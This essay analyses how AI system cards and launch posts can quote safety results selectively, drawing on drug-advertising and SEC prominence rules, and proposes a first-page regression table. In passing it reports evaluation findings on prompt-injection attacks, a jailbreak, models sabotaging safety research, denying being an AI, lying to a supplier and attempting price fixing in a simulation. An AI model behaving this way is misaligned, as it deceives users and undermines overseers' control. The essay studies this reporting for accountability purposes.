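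Two journals are a small sample, and their editors may have differed from editors elsewhere in other ways. But if the pattern holds for AI, another voluntary checklist will achieve little unless someone returns incomplete system cards to their writers.

An abstract that includes every item on the checklist can still mislead. One of those items is a general interpretation of the results in the conclusion, and Boutron and colleagues found a lot of spin in conclusions.

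### Fair balance in drug advertising

US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require advertisements for prescription drugs to strike a "fair balance" between information on side effects and effectiveness. Risks must be about as prominent and readable as benefits, and the agency can consider typography, headlines, contrast and white space when judging this. A true statement of the risks in one part of an advertisement doesn't correct a misleading claim in another part.

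Under an equivalent rule, a developer that advertised a record score on one safety test in a model's launch post would also have to report a decline on a related test in that post, not only in the system card. Both results would have to appear at similar length and in similar type.

Fair balance is legally binding, but compliance has been patchy. In *Adherence of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals to FDA Guidelines and Content for Safe Prescribing* (2011), Korenstein, Keyhani and colleagues checked 83 advertisements aimed at doctors. Only 15 clearly followed all the FDA guidelines they examined, and about half broke at least one. More than half failed to quantify serious risks. Some of these verdicts are debatable because "balance" is open to interpretation, but the failure to quantify risks is harder to dispute.

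An advertisement can also include all the usual risk information and still leave readers misinformed. In *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch showed people advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of which worked much better. Some people saw the usual page of small print about risks, and others saw a table of benefits and side effects instead. In the small-print group, 8% recognised that the better drug was a lot more effective, compared with 70% in the table group. The two drugs had similar side effects, which 38% of the small-print group and 80% of the table group recognised.

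A fair-balance rule for AI would therefore have to require more than equal space for good and bad results. Readers could learn very little from a paragraph of small print about Fable 5's regressions, even if it took up as much room as the praise.

### The prominence rule in company accounts

Companies often publish adjusted profits that leave out costs they consider unusual, such as the cost of closing a factory. Standard accounting rules, known in the US as GAAP, require companies to count these costs, so a company can report a loss under GAAP and an adjusted profit for the same quarter. The adjusted profit may be accurate and even useful, but a headline that gives only that figure is selective.

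The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires companies that report an adjusted figure to present the comparable GAAP figure with "equal or greater prominence". The rule covers many company filings as well as earnings releases. In 2016 the SEC's staff published examples of violations, including giving only the adjusted figure in a headline, setting it in larger type, and calling it a "record" without an equally prominent description of the GAAP result. Companies must also show how to get from one figure to the other.

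The rule is binding, but penalties can be small. In 2018 the security company ADT paid $100,000 to settle charges that it had given adjusted figures too much prominence in two earnings releases.

Elliott tested the effect of prominence in *Are Investors Influenced by Pro Forma Emphasis and Reconciliations in Earnings Announcements?* (2006). Non-professional investors changed their judgements depending on which earnings figure a release emphasised, even when it included both. A side-by-side reconciliation reduced the effect. This is fairly direct evidence that order and emphasis influence readers who have all the numbers.

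It is harder to show that the SEC's rule itself has worked. *The Impact of the SEC's Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures* (Heflin and Hsu, 2008) found that after the rules took effect in 2003, companies left out costs somewhat less often, and the profits they announced were less likely to match or beat analysts' forecasts. The prominence requirement took effect at the same time as the duty to reconcile the figures, so the study can't separate their effects.

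Some evidence also counts against the SEC's suspicion of prominent adjusted figures. Chen, Gee and Neilson report in *Disclosure Prominence and the Quality of Non-GAAP Earnings* (2021) that companies tended to give these figures more prominence when their quality was higher. Some companies evidently lead with an adjusted figure because it is the better guide.

The same difficulty would arise with AI, where no test has the status of GAAP. Suppose a regulator made a well-known outside benchmark the standard measure of resistance to hidden instructions. Gray Swan's would have been an obvious candidate, but its result was the least informative of the four on such attacks in the Fable 5 card. Anthropic gave that result the most prominence in the card's summary, which critics objected to, and a prominence rule could have forced it to do so.

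### California, New York and the EU

The AI laws mostly require disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier model's transparency report to include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

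Developers must publish the report "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites. That phrase could in principle support a rule about prominence within the report, but the law also accepts a system card that contains the required information. The law doesn't specify where in the card the information should be, so a developer can probably comply with a summary on page 250.

California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban extends beyond the transparency report, so it could apply to a launch post. But the law defines catastrophic risk as only the risk of contributing, through specified kinds of conduct, to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Fable 5's regressions on self-harm and invented attachments fall outside that definition.

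Anthropic's alignment risk rating is closer to what the law covers. The executive summary of the Fable 5 card called this risk "very low" but didn't mention that it was higher than for models before Mythos Preview. A regulator would have to argue that the omission made the statement materially misleading, which seems difficult because the card states the comparison elsewhere. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A California State Assembly analysis lists that exemption among the changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

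New York's RAISE Act requires transparency reports to contain the same seven basic items as in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that developers must also publish the report clearly and conspicuously, as in California. A National Law Review summary, which apparently describes the Act before its March 2026 amendment, mentions a ban on knowingly misleading "omissions" as well as statements. Davis Wright Tremaine's heading for the amended version refers only to statements. If the amendment removed the word "omissions", the Act no longer contains the part that came closest to covering selective quotation.

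The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Financial regulators are used to dealing with how prominently information is presented, so New York may be more likely than California to adopt a rule on presentation, though nothing suggests that the office is planning one.

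The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based largely on the code, has the developer write a full model report before release and publish summaries of its reports "as necessary". The full report would go to the EU's AI Office, so the public might see only the developer's summary. Readers of the Fable 5 summary, by contrast, can turn to page 79 of the full system card.

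It is too early to measure how these laws affect system cards. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the Californian law "foundational but limited" and raises the question of whether regulation centred on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk.

### Could consumer law reach a launch post?

US consumer law is older and much broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it nationally, can act against almost any deceptive business practice. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. This test is similar to asking whether a reasonable reader would revise a claim after seeing the omitted result. The FTC usually presumes that information about health or safety is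 material. It also warns that accurate text further down may not make up for a false headline, because people may read only the headline.

The FTC's case against Workado resembles the problem with averages. The company advertised that its software could identify AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained only on academic writing and that it was 53% accurate in independent tests on general text. Workado settled in 2025 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. A developer's score from one kind of material can be deceptive when the advertisement implies that it holds for all kinds.

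A case against Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 would be harder. Saying nothing about self-harm is usually not deceptive in itself, so the FTC would have to show that the omission made another statement in the post misleading. The obvious candidate is "safe for general use". Anthropic could reply that the phrase referred to safeguards against misuse, that the post linked to the full card, and that "safe" is too vague to be a factual claim. The post's statement that misaligned behaviour was "similar to that of Opus 4.8" is more specific, but Anthropic has the audit results to support it.

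Who was misled also matters. The FTC has protected small businesses as well as individuals, so a small charity that bought access for a support line might count as a consumer. A bank with its own lawyers and testers would have more trouble explaining why it relied on a blog post. Customers can't sue under the federal law themselves, but many states' consumer laws let them sue.

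## A card layout that is harder to quote selectively

None of the AI laws in California, New York or the EU specifies what goes on the first page of a system card, so a developer that wants its findings quoted fairly has to design its own layout. The layout proposed here has eight parts. Some adapt rules from medicine and finance, and each responds to a fault in a published card.

| Part | Fault it answers | Main cost |
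|---|---|---|
| A first-page table of every regression beyond a stated size | Declines scattered over eighty pages | Critics get a ready-made list |
| A rule, published before testing, for which earlier models appear | Comparison rows that change from test to test | An awkward row when the model line-up changes |
| Older models re-run whenever a test changes | Scores that readers can't compare with older cards | Computing and staff time |
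| A range on every score | Gains treated as progress and losses as noise | Some welcome results turn out to be uncertain |
| The worst category beside each average | Averages that hide a decline | Small categories give noisy results |
| A section number after every safety claim in the launch post | Claims that are broader than the tests behind them | Clumsier prose and slower approval |
| All results in a machine-readable file | Scores that appear only as bars in a chart | Developers need common names for models and tests |
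| A dated changelog | Quotations that outlive a correction | A public record of mistakes |

### Deciding what goes on the first page

A rule should decide which results go on the first page, leaving little to the writer's judgement. For tests that produce a failure rate, a developer could list every result where the rate rose by at least a quarter and by at least one percentage point. A rise from 4% to 5% would just qualify. The one-point minimum keeps out tiny changes in very rare failures, but it could also keep out small rises in harms where a single case is serious, such as help with biological weapons. For those harms, the developer should list any rise it can distinguish from chance.

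Some behaviours have no failure rate because a judge model scores them on a scale. For these, the developer could list the behaviours that score significantly worse when both models face the same scenarios. Anthropic already runs such paired tests on destructive actions in coding sessions.

The rule for failure rates does not require statistical significance. Such a requirement would exclude Fable 5's decline from Mythos Preview on long conversations about self-harm, which is only about 1.2 standard errors. It would also let a developer hide almost any decline by running a small test. Listing the decline with its range is better because readers can see how uncertain it is.

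The developer also has to decide in advance what it will count. In each of 40 scenarios in Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts to hijack the model with hidden instructions. With safeguards on, 0.41% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and none against Mythos Preview, a difference well below the one-point minimum. But the attacker succeeded at least once in 11 of the 40 scenarios against Mythos 5 and in none against Mythos Preview, a rise from 0% to 27.5% that would go near the top of the page. Both counts are correct, so a developer that chose between them after seeing the results could always pick the more favorable one.

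A simple rule for the comparison rows would be to name the newest model on general release and the most capable earlier model. In the Fable 5 card, these would have been Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Ghosh and colleagues leave pre-test commitments to separate preregistration systems, since published results seldom record them. A developer could more simply print the rule for its next card at the end of the current one. Two rows won't show a weakness that both older models share, so the body of the card should also give the best score of any earlier model.

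### A sample first page for Fable 5

The tables below apply these rules to a selection of results that Anthropic prints as numbers in chapters 4 to 6 of the card. A real first page would have to include every result that met the rule. All the figures are failure rates, so lower is better. The brackets show 95% ranges, taken from the card's own margins (assuming those are 95% intervals) or calculated from the number of prompts, treating each answer as independent.

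These results were worse than for at least one of the two older models:

| What the model did | New model | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented material that was missing from a request | Mythos 5: 18% (15–22) | 9% (7–12) | 6% (4–8) | 6.3.3.4 |
| Followed hidden instructions in a browser, with the safeguards in use at launch (0% with the planned update) | Mythos 5: 6.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.2.2.3 |
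| Complied with malicious coding requests | Mythos 5: 9.8% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 5.1.1 |
| Continued sabotage of safety research that was already under way (UK AI Security Institute) | Mythos 5: 14% | 1% | 2% | 6.2.4 |
| Responded inappropriately in long conversations about self-harm, through the API | Fable 5: 42% (28–56) | 39% (29–49) | 30% (17–43) | 4.3.1 |
| Did not admit to being an AI while playing a human (harder test) | Fable 5: 41% | 41% | 29% | 6.3.3.5 |
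| Complied with harmful tasks when operating a computer | Mythos 5: 14% (9–22) | 18% (14–24) | 6% (3–12) | 5.1.2 |

These were better than for at least one of them, by the same rule in reverse:

| What the model did | New model | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not carry out permitted coding requests about security | Mythos 5: 0.4% | 5.2% | 8.9% | 5.1.1 |
| Partly refused to help with safety research (UK AI Security Institute) | Mythos 5: 7.2% | 15.5% | 14.6% | 6.2.4 |
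| Responded inappropriately in long conversations about self-harm, on claude.ai | Fable 5: 4% (0–10) | 15% (8–22) | not offered there | 4.3.1 |
| Followed hidden instructions while coding, with safeguards | Mythos 5: 0.41% | 2.09% | 0.0% | 5.2.2.1 |
| Followed hidden instructions within 100 attempts (Gray Swan) | Mythos 5: 4.8% | 9.6% | 6.1% | 5.2.1 |
| Gave harmful help in response to a single request, through the API | Fable 5: 3.06% (2.85–3.27) | 2.54% (2.41–2.67) | 4.14% (3.90–4.38) | 4.1.1 |

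The rule identifies at least one decline that is easy to miss in the text. In the harder test of honesty about identity, the developer has told the model to stay in character as a human professional, and the user asks an indirect question, such as whether they can meet in person. Mythos Preview admitted to being an AI in 71% of cases and Fable 5 in 59%. Anthropic gives both figures but doesn't call the difference a regression, so a reader searching the card for "regression" would miss this decline.

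Eight of the thirteen rows have no range because outsiders can't calculate a reliable one. The malicious coding test, for example, used 61 prompts, each run ten times. The decline from Opus 4.8 would be 3.4 standard errors if the ten runs were independent, but only 1.1 if all ten runs of a prompt always had the same result. The true figure is probably between the two, and Anthropic has the individual results needed to calculate it.

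The overall rate in the last row should appear with the score for the worst of the 16 policy areas, which the card doesn't identify. If the model did equally well in all 16 areas and the areas were equally large, the lowest score would still be about 1.8 standard errors below the true level on average, by chance alone. Printing the same area's score for the older models would guard against mistaking this for a real weakness. Many other results could not go into the sample because the card doesn't give their values. At least eight of the sixteen declines between pages 79 and 161 appear only in charts without values.

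### What the launch post could say

A launch post contradicts the first page if it makes a claim and a row covered by that claim shows the opposite. These invented sentences show how the test works:

| Sentence in a launch post | Consistent with the sample page? |
|---|---|
| "On claude.ai, Fable 5 handles long conversations about self-harm better than Opus 4.8." | Yes |
| "Fable 5 handles conversations about self-harm better than Opus 4.8." | No, because it did no better through the API |
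| "Mythos 5 resists hidden instructions better than Opus 4.8 when it writes code." | Yes |
| "Fable 5 is our most robust public model against hidden instructions." | No, until the updated browser safeguards are in use |
| "Fable 5 turns away fewer legitimate security requests than Opus 4.8." | No, because the result is for Mythos 5 |
| "Fable 5 is safer than Opus 4.8." | No |

The fourth sentence is close to a real one on page 91 of the card, where Anthropic introduces prompt injection and calls Fable 5 "our most robust generally-available model". Six pages later, a table shows that, with the safeguards then in use, browser attacks succeeded thirteen times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. The claim may refer to the model without safeguards, but the browser result was mixed there, with attacks succeeding in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8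 with extended reasoning and 17.8% without it. The claim would have been fair with the planned update.

The fifth sentence is wrong because the test ran without the safeguards that Fable 5 uses to intercept requests about cybersecurity. With them, a customer might well find that Fable 5 turns away more legitimate requests. For the same reason, Anthropic's critics can't fairly quote the 9.8% for malicious coding requests as a result for Fable 5. The first page helps in both cases by naming the configuration in every row.

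Each safety claim in the post would end with a section number, such as "(system card, 4.3.1)". A writer trying to add a reference for "safer than Opus 4.8" would discover that no single section supports it. Somebody who knows the card would also have to approve the post, which takes time in the busiest week of a release.

### Data files and re-runs

Re-running older models is probably the most expensive part of the layout, but it is feasible. For its statement on alignment in the Fable 5 card, the UK AI Security Institute reran all its tests on the release versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, using the same reasoning setting for every model. If a developer changes only the grader, as Anthropic did for malicious coding requests, it can avoid a full re-run by saving the old answers and scoring them with the new grader.

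A machine-readable file would contain one line for each result. The line for the browser test might read: Claude Mythos 5; extended reasoning on; launch safeguards; browser test, June 2026 version; share of attempts that succeeded; 6.5%. It would also give the number of attempts and the range. The developer already has this information, so most of the work would be agreeing on names. Ghosh and colleagues found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources, and had to build software to match them.

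Ghosh and colleagues found that, where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test and the developers 0.0%. They also argue that forms completed by hand have a poor record of adoption. The software that runs the tests should therefore generate the file, and the first page could be generated from the same file to prevent copying errors.

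### Partial versions already in use

The Fable 5 card's changelog is specific about some corrections. On June 11, for example, Anthropic named the section it had corrected and recorded that Fable 5 had done best on a vending-machine benchmark at "high effort", not "max effort" as the card had first said. Anthropic also kept the card's discussion of how the original version of one safeguard might affect the model's welfare, with a note that this version was no longer in use. But for a figure in the welfare chapter, the changelog records only that Anthropic corrected "a minor error" in the description. Someone who had quoted that description can't tell from the changelog whether the quotation is still accurate. Each entry should include the old and new wording and indicate whether a first-page result has changed.

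Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a permanent identifier for each safety hazard that a developer fixes, to complement the numbers that security teams already use for software flaws. If a developer assigned an identifier when it first reported a regression, it could cite the same identifier in a later card when reporting the fix, and readers could look up everything published about the problem.

Quoting outside testers directly makes it harder for a developer to soften their findings. In several places, Anthropic prints the UK AI Security Institute's findings in the institute's own words, including its warnings about the limits of its tests. Anthropic paraphrases the findings of Andon Labs, which ran the vending-machine simulation. The paraphrase candidly reports that Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted lower prices, and that it tried to fix prices more than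 twice as often as Opus 4.8, even after adjusting for Fable 5's much larger number of emails. But readers can't tell whether Andon Labs or Anthropic offered the number of emails as an explanation, and Anthropic doesn't give the price-fixing rates themselves.

Even when a card prints one tester's own words, anyone can still quote a tester with more favorable results. On page 69, Anthropic reports that an unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks and that Fable 5 complied with 0% of harmful single requests about cyberattacks. On page 66, the institute describes a new jailbreak that got answers to such requests within a few hours. The results are compatible because one tester used known methods and the other invented its own, but a launch post could quote only the 0%. One remedy would be to let each outside tester write a line on the first page.

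Claude Mythos Preview's review of the alignment chapter is the most unusual of these measures. The model could read many of Anthropic's internal discussions, which no outside reader can, and it disclosed that staff had expected some of the regressions. Anthropic admits that the review is slightly warmer in tone than the model's accompanying list of concerns seemed to justify, but it doesn't publish the list. The reviewer is one of the company's own products, and it mistakenly described the new model's alignment as its own. When Anthropic let it see earlier reviews, it tended to write nearly the same review again.

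A model reviewer would be more useful with a narrower task. Anthropic asked for high-level considerations in one chapter and specifically not for minor mistakes. It could instead give a model the summary, the launch post and the data file, and ask which results in the file conflict with each sentence of the summary and post. People could check the answers quickly, and this check would probably have caught the summary's "low" where the body of the card had "very low".

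In November, OpenAI came closer to a first page of regressions with the list of highlights in its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting there that Astra is its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. However, none of the declines has a figure in the list as he reproduces it. OpenAI also compares both models with GPT-6 Astra on alignment, so a customer replacing GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol can't tell from the highlights whether alignment got better or worse.

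The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 also usefully lists seven things that the automated behavioural audit leaves out, such as very long sessions and impossible tasks. A table of regressions would still be worth having, because the card also reports that the rate of safe responses through the API in long conversations about biological weapons fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1.

### Objections to the layout

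A developer could follow this layout and still look good by running easier tests, because the layout covers only reporting. It does make the problem easier to see, since older models will also get nearly perfect scores on a test that is too easy. The first page should also list every test the developer has dropped since its previous card, with the reason. Anthropic no longer reports the part of Gray Swan's benchmark in which the user is the attacker. It explains in a footnote that this section of the card concerns attacks by third parties, which is reasonable, but few people will look for a missing test in a footnote.

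Critics would quote the table of declines by itself, perhaps under a headline such as "Seven ways Fable 5 got worse", even though three of the seven are declines only from Mythos Preview, which most customers could never use. A screenshot of a row would at least include the comparison models and test conditions, but no layout can stop someone from copying a single figure without them. A developer that published such a table would also face more criticism than its competitors, unless they all adopted it together.

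Tests become outdated, and this layout allows developers to replace them. On the older version of the identity test, for example, Mythos 5 was truthful in 99% of cases and Mythos Preview in 100%, so the test hardly distinguished between them. Anthropic added the harder version and ran the older models on it as well. The two models scored 58% and 71%, a gap the old test could not show. Anthropic published both sets of results, and every developer should do this for at least one release when it replaces a test.

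Re-running tests on older models need not delay a launch by much, because the developer can do it while still training the new model. Late changes are harder to accommodate, but after Mythos 5 did badly in the browser test, Anthropic developed new safeguards and tested Mythos 5 and three older models with them before publishing the card. A developer that runs out of time can mark a row as pending and fill it in later through the changelog.

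The layout cannot stop a reporter from ignoring the first page or quoting only one row of it. But it changes what is easiest to copy, and it makes a misleading quotation easier to correct because a reader can reply with a section number instead of an argument.

### How to test it

A randomised experiment could test whether any of this would change what people write. Researchers could recruit people who write news items or internal briefings for a living and give each one of two versions of the Fable 5 card. One version would begin with the published executive summary and the other with a complete first page like the sample above. The rest of the card would be identical. The researchers would change the names of the company and its models so that opinions about Anthropic mattered less. Each participant would have 30 minutes to write 100 words on whether the new model is safer than the one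 it replaces.

The main outcome would be the share of items that are misleading, meaning that a reasonable reader would revise the item's conclusion after seeing a result it left out. Two raters who didn't know which version the writer had received would judge each item. They would count items that were too alarming as well as those that were too reassuring, because otherwise a first page that merely frightened people would appear to work.

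Boutron, Yavchitz and their colleagues found spin in roughly half of the medical abstracts and press releases they studied, so half is a plausible starting point for the items based on the published summary. The study would need about 170 writers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35%, and recruiting 200 per group would allow for dropouts. Detecting a fall to 45% would take about 1,560 per group, so the smaller study could miss a modest benefit.

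The writers could also answer eight questions about the model's safety, such as whether a company that moves from Opus 4.8 would be more or less exposed to hidden instructions when the model browses the web. The new model should be better on four of the questions and worse on the other four, so that nobody could score well just by being optimistic or pessimistic. If scores had a standard deviation of two questions, 200 people per group would be enough to detect an average difference of a little over half a question.

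A third group of 200 could receive the published summary with the first-page results included in its sentences. If these writers misled as rarely as those with the table, the benefit would come from the figures rather than the table format, and developers could keep their prose summaries as long as they included the figures.
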